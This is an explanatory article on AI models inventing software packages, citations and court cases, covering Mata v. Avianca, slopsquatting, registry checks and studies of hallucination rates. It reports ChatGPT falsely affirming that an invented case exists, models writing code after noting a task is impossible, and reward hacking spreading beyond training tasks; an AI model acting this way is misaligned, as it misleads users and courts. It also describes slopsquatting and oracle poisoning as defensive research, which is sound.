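# Invented packages, citations, cases and people: false existence claims by AI models and whether they can be trained away

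## Invented names and the registries they can be checked against

Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and most coding assistants, learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. They sometimes name software packages, journal articles or court opinions that do not exist. Researchers call this "hallucination", a loose term for fluent text that is false or has no basis. Unlike most other falsehoods, invented names can often be looked up. A program can check a package name against a repository's list in a fraction of a second, but there is no such list for deciding whether a summary of a war is fair. Some researchers therefore measure invented names separately, and some try to train models not to produce them.

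An existence claim states or implies that a named thing exists, and most only imply it. Importing a package in a program implies that the package exists, because the program cannot run without it. Likewise, a lawyer who cites an opinion in a brief implies to the court that the opinion exists.

### What models invent

The smallest things models invent are functions. A software library has a fixed set of functions that programs can call, known as its application programming interface or API, and a model can write a call to a function that isn't in it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example `np.linear_regression`. NumPy, the Python library for numerical work that programmers abbreviate as "np", has no such function, though the name is plausible and other libraries do fit linear regressions. Strong models make the same mistake. In *Refusing the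 Impossible* (2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan tested 17 models on programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy. Even the model that made things up least often called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, a method missing from Java's standard library, in a task that had a valid solution.

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs by name with one command. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and was repeatedly told to install `huggingface-cli`. No package had that name; the real tool was an optional part of a package with a different name. Lanyado then published a harmless package under the invented name, which prevents anyone else from claiming it through slopsquatting, the registration of names that models tend to invent. *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama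 and colleagues, defines a package hallucination as a reference to a package that is not in the relevant registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts names from the wrong ecosystem, as when a model offers a Python programmer a package that exists only for JavaScript.

Invented papers tend to combine real parts, so each part looks plausible by itself even though the combination does not exist. The hand inspection in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found references that pair a real venue, such as the software engineering conference ICSE, with a title that no index contains. The author lists recombine surnames from the right research area, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, sometimes has the correct form but links to nothing.

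In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. This is a milder failure than inventing a judge unprompted, because the researchers supplied the name, but it leaves the reader with the same false belief that the judge exists.

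### Mata v. Avianca

The court case *Mata v. Avianca* made invented citations notorious. A federal court in New York sanctioned two lawyers and their firm in the case in June 2023. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reconstructs the episode from sworn testimony and the log of the ChatGPT session.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine".

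Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The reply discussed the law in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases", and later for "more cases". Each of these later requests presupposed that such cases existed. ChatGPT produced cases with party names, judges, facts and legal reasoning. Schwartz never had the full text of any of them, but he quoted ChatGPT's excerpts in a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023.

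Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cited cases. The court searched too, could not find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to hand over copies. The lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had invented both the case and the litigants in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which purported to be a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter* at page 1339. The case printed there is *J.D. v. Azar*, from another court. The docket number on the supposed opinion belonged to a third case, and one of the three judges it named sat on a different appeals court. Partway through the opinion, the plaintiff changed from Susan Varghese, suing over a wrongful death, to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the ruling was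 not authentic and that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist, and Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000. Many similar cases have followed, and by May 2026 Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* had collected 1,455 decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings.

Schwartz had looked *Varghese* up on a free website and found nothing. When he read that Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases either, he told the court, he assumed that ChatGPT had got them from somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and got the reply that it "does indeed exist" and was available on the two big commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply stated outright the false claim that had earlier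 only been implied. Castel did not accept that Schwartz had acted in good faith for as long as he said. Still, his excuse has some merit in general, because the meaning of a failed search depends on what was searched.

### Two kinds of registry

A registry here is a list against which someone can check a name. Some registries settle existence by definition. Python's standard installer fetches packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), so a package that PyPI doesn't list doesn't exist for someone using the ordinary install command. The npm registry plays the same role for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, could therefore check a name by sending a request to the registry's server. A response code of 200 means that the package exists, 404 means that it does not, and any other code is inconclusive. Functions can be checked in much the same way against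 the library's own code, such as the code of a given version of NumPy.

Even in a registry of this kind, a lookup shows only whether an exact name is registered at that moment. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes finding instructions to run `react-codeshift`, a package that nobody had published, and claiming the name on npm on 14 January 2026. A model that produced the name in 2025 was inventing it, but a lookup today finds a package. Churilov deals with this by comparing the date each package appeared with the date the model named it. The exact name matters because Python code often imports a package under a different name from its registered one. For example, `import yaml` loads the package PyYAML. A check that treats every imported name as a package name will mark some correct programs as wrong.

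Other registries record only part of what exists. A paper exists whether or not indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed list it, so if a title is missing, either the model made it up or the index does not cover it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, calls the task "an open-world lookup", meaning that there is no complete list to check against. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of index can matter. It labels a reference fabricated when four bibliographic indexes and a manual review fail to find it. One of the four, OpenAlex, recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine, which a check against biomedical indexes alone would presumably have labelled fabricated.

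Web addresses raise the same problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. A page that once existed would therefore count as hallucinated if the archive never visited it.

Court opinions fall somewhere between the two. CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, is incomplete, so a miss there proves little. A court's own docket comes much closer to settling by definition whether a case exists, and the clerk's answer about *Varghese* had that kind of authority. A citation to a printed reporter also gives a volume and page, so if another case occupies that page, the citation is wrong even if the database is incomplete. The check on *Varghese* could therefore refute the citation, whereas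 Schwartz's search had only failed to find the case. Someone can check a supposed federal judge against court rosters, but no comparable list covers everyone who might have written a memo or given an interview.

### How a model produces a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software picks one, usually among the likelier ones, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

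P(name | prompt) = P(token₁ | prompt) × P(token₂ | prompt, token₁) × P(token₃ | prompt, token₁, token₂) × …

None of these factors is checked against a list of things that exist. Eriksen explains `react-codeshift` as a blend of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. On that account, each piece of the name was likely to follow the one before it, but no existing package had the full name. The model produces real names by the same calculation. It reproduces names that occur often in the training text, because their tokens follow one another with high probability, but it may turn a rare name into something similar. Magesh and colleagues compare this to a closed-book exam. Many products now retrieve documents and place them in the prompt, which makes the names in those documents much more probable. The model still writes its answer one token at a time,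 however, and can depart from the documents.

### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller set of example answers, so the model picks up their form and manner. In preference optimisation, a person or another model judges which of two answers to the same question is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies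 often release models from more than one stage, so researchers such as Naboulsi can compare how often each invents sources.

The effect of training on invented names depends heavily on where the reward comes from. If it comes from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, a citation that merely looks right can score high. With execution feedback, the trainer runs the model's code and rewards code that works. A grounded reward relies on an outside source, such as a registry or a set of retrieved documents. The procedure that labels each name valid or invented during training is called the oracle, and gaps in the registry it uses cause labeling errors. The trainer must also decide how to reward abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the thing does not seem to exist. If abstention earns no reward and a wrong name brings no penalty, guessing can only raise the score.

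### Fabricated and misgrounded citations

A fabricated citation points to a work or case that does not exist, while a misgrounded citation points to a real one that does not support the claim it is cited for. Magesh and colleagues illustrate misgrounding with the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, even though the statement is true and the case is real. They call the statement ungrounded if it has no citation.

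Charlotin counts ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law in the *Mata* filings. Castel found that the invented *Varghese* opinion gave a correct citation for *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about sanctions for misconduct by lawyers, but used it to support a point about bankruptcy. ChatGPT also cited a 2008 appeals ruling called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* that does not exist, although the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996.

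A registry lookup catches fabricated citations but not misgrounded ones. It would also pass *Luther v. Locke*, which the tool credited to a fictional judge. Magesh and colleagues think misgrounded citations may be more dangerous than fabricated ones, because to catch one a reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim.

### Counting inventions

Published rates of invention use different denominators, so invention can look rare or common in the same output. The mention-level rate is the share of all names a model produced that are invented. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and name 50 packages, with four names in each of nine answers and fourteen in the other. If each model invents four names, both have a mention-level rate of 8%, but a model's answer-level rate is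 10% if its invented names are all in one answer and 40% if they are in four different answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the four inventions fall | All in the long answer | One in each of four short answers |
| Mention-level rate | 4 of 50 = 8% | 4 of 50 = 8% |
| Answer-level rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Average of the rates within each answer | 2.9% | 10% |

The last row shows a third measure that some studies report. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls it the macro rate and calls the pooled mention-level figure the micro rate. In most of its experiments, as with Model A, the micro rate was higher, which means that questions that drew long lists of packages also drew a higher proportion of invented ones.

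Refusals lower the answer-level rate but not the mention-level rate, because a refusal contains no names. If Model B declines five more questions, its answer-level rate over all fifteen drops to 27%, while its mention-level rate stays at 8%. Among five models, Churilov found that GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate and the lowest answer-level rate, largely because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

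## Three views on what to do about invented names

A program can look up whether a name exists, and people have drawn three conclusions from this. On the training view, invented names are the best place to teach a model honesty. On the harder-errors view, they are the smaller and easier part of the problem, and effort should go to stopping models from misusing real sources and real code. On the checking view, the model can stay as it is, as long as a program looks up every name before anyone relies on it. The views overlap, and some researchers give arguments for two of them.

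### The training view

1. Naming a thing that does not exist is a different error from getting a real thing wrong.
2. Where there is a registry, a program can label each name real or invented without human judgement.
3. Training moves a model towards whatever earns reward, so a reward based on a lookup is safer than one based on how an answer looks.
4. A model that learns not to guess at names will also guess less about things that nobody can look up.

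Therefore, invented names are the best place to train a model to be honest.

Dasu and colleagues call a program an error if it has a bug but everything it refers to is real, and a hallucination if it contains something with no basis. Either kind may fail its test on an ordinary programming task, and the failure doesn't show which fault caused it.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) list the domains where a program can do the labeling: package registries, bibliographic databases, API specifications and formal systems such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They exclude open-ended factual claims because nobody has solved automatic verification for those. Their training method, adaptive unlearning, uses a registry to label names the model produced, so it needs no human annotators.

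Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, call scientific citations a "uniquely verifiable object" to explain why they chose them for an audit of 111 million references. They were not proposing to train anything, but their reason also applies to training. The usual alternatives to a lookup are human evaluators, who are expensive, and language models, which may add their own biases to the labels.

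Naboulsi argues for basing the reward on a lookup, on the grounds that a training setup selects for invention if it rewards citations without checking that they exist. Naboulsi considers this a possible but unproven explanation of how current models behave.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and none of Spracklen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, or Naboulsi asserts it. Spracklen and colleagues aim to suppress invented package names, not to make a model honest, and they say their method does not cover errors that spread across a whole clause. One reason to take the premise seriously is an experiment by Qi and colleagues, which Naboulsi describes. They trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. The model then misbehaved far outside those tasks. If a bad habit can spread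 like that, a good one might too, though the experiment did not test this.

Without the fourth premise, the argument supports only the smaller claim that training is a good way to reduce invented names. Spracklen and colleagues defend this claim against people who would only filter a model's output. A filter leaves the model inventing names as often as before. It also needs access to the registry and adds some time to every answer, and if it rejects an answer, the model may invent another name on the next try. Training changes the model's weights, so the improvement remains even where nobody runs a filter. Spracklen and colleagues do not offer training as a replacement for checking.

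### The harder-errors view

1. People cite a source to support a claim and install a package to do a job, and a name can be real without doing either.
2. Models misuse real things more often than they invent things.
3. Misuse is also harder to detect, whereas a lookup or a test run exposes most invented names.
4. A model can stop inventing names without getting any better at using real ones.

Therefore, effort should go first to misuse, and nobody should take a falling rate of invented names as a sign of honesty.

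Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, takes this position on citations. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Hosseini called an audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, "low-hanging fruit". Hosseini considers AI-generated citations that are not wholly invented but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a "bigger and more important problem", and says researchers are far from being able even to detect them. Hosseini also objected that the audit counted all references alike, although some effectively serve as data for a paper's conclusions and others could be removed without affecting them.

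Biased citation is particularly hard to catch, because each reference can exist and support its sentence while the list as a whole leaves out contrary findings. Zhao and colleagues found signs of a different bias in papers that contained apparently invented references. The real references in those papers leaned more towards already prominent authors than the references in similar papers did, a pattern that can't be found by looking up each reference.

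Zhao and colleagues supply arguments to both sides. They call citation checking one of the easiest problems in detecting hallucinations, and they describe real sources cited for claims they don't contain as the more common form of the problem. Supporters of the training view would begin with invented names because they are easy to identify, and supporters of the harder-errors view expect little benefit from success for the same reason.

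Willison (2025) makes the argument for code in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. When a programmer runs code that calls an invented method, it stops with an error message, and the programmer can fix the call or pass the message back to the model. Many coding agents do this automatically. Willison argues that the real risk is code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Willison agrees that invented methods are a separate issue from bugs, so one can accept that distinction without accepting the training view. The argument is weaker for packages, because if an attacker has registered the invented name, the package installs without an error message.

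Rewarding a model only for naming things that exist would not prevent misuse, because the model could earn the reward by replacing invented names with any real ones. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a system in which a small model searches for the paper that a passage should cite. The model can only answer with a paper that it has retrieved and that Semantic Scholar, an academic search index, has on record. This ensures that the paper exists, so the reward depends instead on whether it is the one the passage's author cited. Matching the author's choice is only a proxy for good citation, since authors sometimes cite badly and another paper may fit equally well.

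This view concerns priorities and what people can conclude from a low rate of invention. It is compatible with training models to invent less. Hosseini and a co-author, David Resnik, expect invented citations to persist because of how language models work.

### The checking view

1. Valid package names form a finite list, so a program can decide every case.
2. Training makes invented names less likely but never impossible.
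3. One remaining invented name can be enough for an attacker who has registered it.
4. A lookup is cheap and works with any model.

Therefore, a program should check every name when the model writes it or when someone installs the package, and the model can stay as it is.

Tsinghua University researchers make this case most directly in *PackMonitor*. Their software leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the model starts to write an install command, the software blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the list, so the model cannot complete an invented one. The researchers argue that earlier remedies, including fine-tuning, only reduce the rate of invention, and that any inventions that remain can be exploited. Even a very small probability of inventing a name will produce some inventions over millions of answers. They also object that fine-tuning can damage a model's general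 ability to write code.

Here the software never lets an invented name through, so the complaint that a model may invent another after a rejection does not apply. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantee holds only if the list is correct and complete, and they have tested it only on Python install commands in chat answers. The list also does not show whether a package suits the task. Once the model has begun an install command, it has to finish with a real name, even if no real package does what the user wants.

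The librarian Tay (2025) argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that academic search tools built on retrieval have largely solved the problem of fabricated citations, and that the right design can "virtually guarantee" that there are none. *ATTRICITE* is one such design, because it can only return papers from an index.

Others, including Topaz and colleagues, recommend that publishers verify references automatically before peer review begins. The group also wants publishers to screen papers they have already published. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references already in the literature will not go away when AI improves. Checking at submission would also catch invented references from every model, including old ones that nobody will retrain.

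Such checks take more work for papers than for packages. In *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, published by ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, IOP Publishing describes screening submissions for hallucinated references. People still have to verify the results.

Security bodies only partly support the checking view. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source software security, recommends dependency checks in the automated process that builds and tests code. But its sample instructions on invented packages only tell the coding assistant not to add dependencies that may be hallucinated. This leaves the judgement to the model, which the checking view is meant to avoid.

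The training and checking views conflict only over whether to leave the model unchanged. A company could both train its model not to invent names and check its output, and Spracklen and colleagues would not object.

### What would decide between them

**Are invented names a separate kind of error?** The training view requires invented names to differ from other falsehoods in how a program can label them, but to arise in a similar way. If they arose differently, learning not to invent names would not reduce other falsehoods. Evidence that the same habit of guessing produces both would therefore favour the training view. If invented names have their own causes, training might still reduce them, but it would be less likely to make models more honest in general, and the case for the harder-errors view would be stronger.

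**How reliable is the lookup?** Training and checking both depend on the lookup, so frequent mistakes in it would favour the harder-errors view. They would also hurt training more than checking, because correcting the list fixes a checker at once but does not undo what a model has learned. Spracklen and colleagues describe "oracle poisoning", in which an attacker registers invented names before training starts, so the lookup labels them valid and training reinforces them. A checker using the same list would also accept them, so evidence that attackers often do this would count against both views unless someone audits the list.

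Models may invent names mostly because they lack the real ones. The obvious remedy would then be to supply the names through retrieval or a list, which supports the case for checking. Another possible explanation is that training has rewarded answers that merely look well sourced. In that case a better reward should help, which supports the case for training. Both explanations can be true, since a model that does not know a name can either guess or say so, and rewards affect which it does. Naboulsi notes that proving the role of reward would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

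The smaller claim for training, that it reduces invented names, holds if a trained model invents fewer names on prompts it has not seen and keeps its other abilities. To test the larger claim, that this training makes a model more honest in general, researchers would train a model only on names and then measure errors that no registry covers, such as misgrounded citations or confident answers to questions it cannot answer. If those errors fell, that would be the strongest evidence for the training view. If they did not change, only the smaller claim would stand. If misgrounded citations rose as fabricated ones fell, the model would have learned to attach its guesses to real names, where they are harder to detect, as the harder-errors view predicts.

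**Is training still needed if names are checked?** The checking view would be stronger if checkers covered everywhere that names enter code and documents, added little delay and rarely rejected real names. The training view would be stronger if many people ran models without a checker, or if invented names often entered by routes the checker didn't cover. If models forced to choose from a list often chose a real but unsuitable name, that would support the harder-errors view.

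The best policy may differ between packages and citations because the harm arises differently. An outsider can make an invented package real by registering its name, which is called slopsquatting, but can't make an invented court opinion real. If a single bad installation can do serious damage, even a low rate of invention is too high for packages, which favours checking. For papers and court filings, the harder-errors view would be stronger if misused sources harmed readers more than invented ones.

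## Whether invented names are a separate kind of error

The training view assumes that naming a thing that does not exist is a different error from getting a real thing wrong. The most direct evidence comes from Dasu and colleagues, who tested whether models recognise programming requests that no program could satisfy. They found a difference between invented packages and other false claims in code. Many errors are still hard to classify, though, because models also say many false things about packages, papers and court cases that exist.

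### The debugger test

Dasu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary code errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it refers to. If a program sorts a list with quicksort, a standard method, but splits the list in the wrong place, that is an ordinary error, because quicksort is real and the debugger only has to move a boundary. Importing a module that the real library torchtext does not contain is a hallucination, because the debugger can only fix the code by replacing the import.

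Ungrounded code, as they also call it, is a wider category than invented names. A program said to compress every possible file may refer only to real things, but the claim contradicts a theorem, so debugging cannot fix it. Dasu and colleagues call such claims absolute hallucinations, because they are false in every language and at all times. An invented package is a relative hallucination, because the claim that it exists becomes true once somebody publishes a package under that name.

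### The experiment

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests designed to catch ungrounded code. They fall into three families:

- **Theoretical impossibilities**, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory.
- **Plausible nonexistent entities**, such as packages, modules, compiler flags and protocols that sound real.
- **Typos, transplants and open tasks**, such as a misspelled package name or a JavaScript library requested in Python.

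Each request came with a note, hidden from the tested model, explaining the problem with it. The researchers phrased each request in one of ten ways, such as a learner's question or a task for internal documentation. They also wrote 91 solvable controls by changing requests as little as possible, for example by replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would do badly on the controls.

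Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each prompt once, giving 6,137 responses. The models ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged each response with the note in view. A response that said a task was impossible but supplied the code anyway counted as a hallucination. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. Most of the disagreements were over controls in which the model had used a real package but invented one of its functions.

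Of the responses to the 270 requests, 54% were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 controls, so they were not refusing at random. The best model hallucinated on 23% of the requests and the worst on 90%.

### Larger models improved less on names

The difference between the first two families is the most relevant result for this question. The table shows the share of responses that were hallucinations.

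| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The smallest models did about equally badly on impossible tasks and invented names. The largest were much better at spotting impossible tasks, but they still went along with most of the invented names, including 85% of the npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, wrote code for all 22 of those packages. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which differ mainly in size, show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The larger one hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical impossibilities and 80% of the nonexistent entities, compared with 30% and 79% for the smaller one.

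One large model, MiniMax-M3, did much better, at 31% on nonexistent entities and 50% on the npm and Rust packages. It also reasoned at great length, and on 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable ones, it used up its output allowance without answering.

This is good evidence that invented names and impossible tasks respond differently to scale. It is weaker evidence for the premise of the training view, because the researchers define both as hallucinations. The study found a difference within ungrounded code but did not measure whether ordinary bugs decline with model size faster or slower than invented names do.

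The two families also don't neatly separate names from everything else. The researchers put fictional algorithms among the theoretical impossibilities, although a fictional algorithm is an invented name too. One request asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a supposed method for indexing text. All 17 models hallucinated, and one credited the method to a mixture of real and made-up authors. No registry lists algorithms, so a program could not have looked it up.

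Hallucination rates also vary widely between types of invented name. Across all models, the rate was 94% for npm packages, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java functions and classes. Among the largest models, it was 87% for npm and 15% for Java, a wider gap than the one between the two families. Each of these groups had at most 20 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

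Dasu and colleagues describe the pattern more simply, as models refusing requests that look suspicious and complying with requests that look ordinary. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the models hallucinated only 14% of the time. A misspelling resembles a name that appears often in the training text, whereas a well-formed fictional name has nothing obvious to contradict it. Famous theorems may help in the same way, because many texts state that certain tasks are impossible and hardly any state that a certain package was never published. On this account, models do worse on names because the warning signs are missing, and invented names need not be a different kind of mistake. The account does not settle whether missing knowledge is the main cause.

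Hallucination rates also varied with the phrasing of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests worded as internal documentation and 63% of those worded as part of modernising a service, compared with 44% of casual questions and 43% of learners' questions. The researchers estimated the gap at about 21 points, with a range of 8 to 34, but each request had only one phrasing, so they were comparing different requests, not the same request reworded. If the gap is real, a coding agent that receives its tasks as routine tickets is at more risk than a person who asks a chatbot a question.

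### Confident, hedged and substituted answers

Of the hallucinations, 66% were confident, with complete code and no warning. In another 19%, the model hedged by saying that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different task without saying so, and the rest were empty or unusable. These shares are rough because the judge matched the human label for behaviour only 67% of the time.

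Better models hedged a larger share of their hallucinations. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as two stages of learning, in which a model first learns to notice a problem and later to act on it. If they are right, some of the remaining hallucinations occur even though the model has noticed a problem, and training or a simple rule about the model's own caveats could remove them. A registry lookup would treat hedged and confident answers alike, although only the hedged ones give the user a reason to check.

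The study's main limitation is that the researchers planted the false names. Accepting a false name from a user is different from inventing one, as models did when they recommended `huggingface-cli` to Lanyado. The two tendencies seem to be related, since models that hallucinated more on the 270 requests also tended to hallucinate more on the solvable controls (a correlation of 0.64). But the rates in the table measure how often models accept a false premise, so they can't be used as estimates of how often models invent packages in ordinary use.

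The study also included no closed frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which may behave differently. The twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters ran in compressed form and the five larger ones ran at full precision, so compression could explain some of the improvement with size. It would not obviously explain why models improved more on theoretical impossibilities than on names.

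### Real packages that do something else

The debugger test and a registry lookup can give different results. A Python programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package `tabula-py`, but a model may recommend `tabula`. That package is also on PyPI, but Schipper (2026) explains in *Slopsquatting* that it is an unrelated tool that lays out tables in plain text and was last released in 2012. The recommendation is not a package hallucination under the definition in *We Have a Package for You!*, because `tabula` is in the registry, but it is one under the debugger test, because the only fix is to replace the package.

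Raj and Sahu (2026) side with the debugger test in *Names Can Hurt*. Their software looks up each name on PyPI and then passes the names that exist to a classifier, which judges them by signs such as the number of maintainers. In runs with two small Llama models, it flagged names as hallucinated 179 times, and 90 of those flags were on names that exist on PyPI. That share is probably too high, because 54 of the 90 flags were on six names, including `tabula` and `pil`, that correct programs import. As with PyYAML, the import name differs from the package name, so a program that uses `tabula-py` properly contains the line `import tabula`. The software reads import lines as well as install commands and can flag that correct line.

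Sometimes nobody can tell from the output which mistake the model made. Dasu and colleagues saw MiniMax-M2.7 recommend `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The PyPI package of that name, published in 2015, is for an unrelated machine-learning method. The model may have invented a name that was already taken or misremembered what a real package does, since either mistake would produce the same install command.

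Functions raise the same problem. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) sorts thousands of mistakes by three coding models. It separates hallucination misuse, in which a function or its input does not exist, from intent misuse, in which the function is real but wrong for the job. In one example of intent misuse, a program needed the length of a vector, but the model called NumPy's `abs`, which only removes the minus signs from the individual numbers. Two programmers worked out the categories together, then labeled the mistakes separately and reached an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. People can therefore apply the distinction consistently, at least after that preparation.

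Dasu and colleagues treat intent misuse as a borderline case. They count it as an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and as a hallucination if the model claims the function does something it does not do. The same call to `abs` could be an error in one program and a hallucination in another, depending on the comment beside it.

Models also do the reverse and attach a fictional name to real code. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent entities, the program used only real packages and functions and would have run, but the model presented it, in a comment or in the explanation, as the thing the user asked for. The false existence claim is in the prose, so a program that checks imports and install commands will not find it.

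### References that are partly real

A package name either matches a registry entry or doesn't, but a reference to a paper has several parts, each of which can be right or wrong. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 references from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, giving each a main label. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had identified all 100 as hallucinated.

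| Main label | What is wrong with the reference | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing in it matches a real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | It mixes real and invented parts | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | Its identifier works but leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | It contains unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | Its title is plausible but belongs to no work | 1 |

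One of the 27 mixed references cites "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning", a real paper that a reader can find by searching for its title. The reference leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds someone who did not write it and gives the wrong conference and year. Another reference lists nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but it gives the wrong title, volume and page range, so a reader would struggle to find the paper.

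Ansari's labels overlap more than they appear to in the table. A total fabrication should have an invented title, venue and identifier, but Ansari gives that label to one reference that names a real journal and another whose identifier leads to a real paper. Ansari also reports that all 100 references combine several kinds of failure, which follows from giving every reference a second label. One person did the coding, and GPTZero was looking for references it could not verify, so the sample cannot show how common invented references are compared with real ones that do not support the text.

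Other researchers classify citation errors differently. *CiteCheck* (2026) calls a reference a minor hallucination if it points to a real work but has a wrong author, year or other detail, and a major one if no real work is similar enough. *CiteAudit* (2026) also counts a wrong venue or year as a hallucination, and reserves its most severe category for references with mistakes in two or more fields. The MuSR reference would be a minor hallucination under *CiteCheck* but would fall in the most severe category under *CiteAudit*.

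İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, shows how much this choice affects a count. Among 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about language models, İlter judged 13 to be fabricated. İlter calls nine of them chimeric, meaning that they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites the 2023 paper "Self-Refine" with its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter does not count four other references that alter a real paper's title or an author's name, including one that gets both the title and the first author's given name wrong.

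These two references differ only in degree. İlter also found 35 real works cited with an identifier that was dead or belonged to another work, which *CiteAudit* would count as hallucinations. Adding these 35 and the four altered references would raise the total from 13 to 52 for the same 50 papers.

### False quotations and misread sources

Courts identify kinds of error that a lookup of case names can't detect. Charlotin's database labels each incident by what the court found, and the main labels are fabricated, false quotes and misrepresented. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* mentions another type, reliance on cases that a later court has overturned. One filing can have several labels, and *Mata v. Avianca* has all three of the main ones. Some filings contain no fabricated case. In two decisions that Charlotin lists for 13 November 2025, Vermont's Supreme Court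 dealt only with a false quotation, and a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases. Looking up the case names would presumably not have revealed a problem in either filing.

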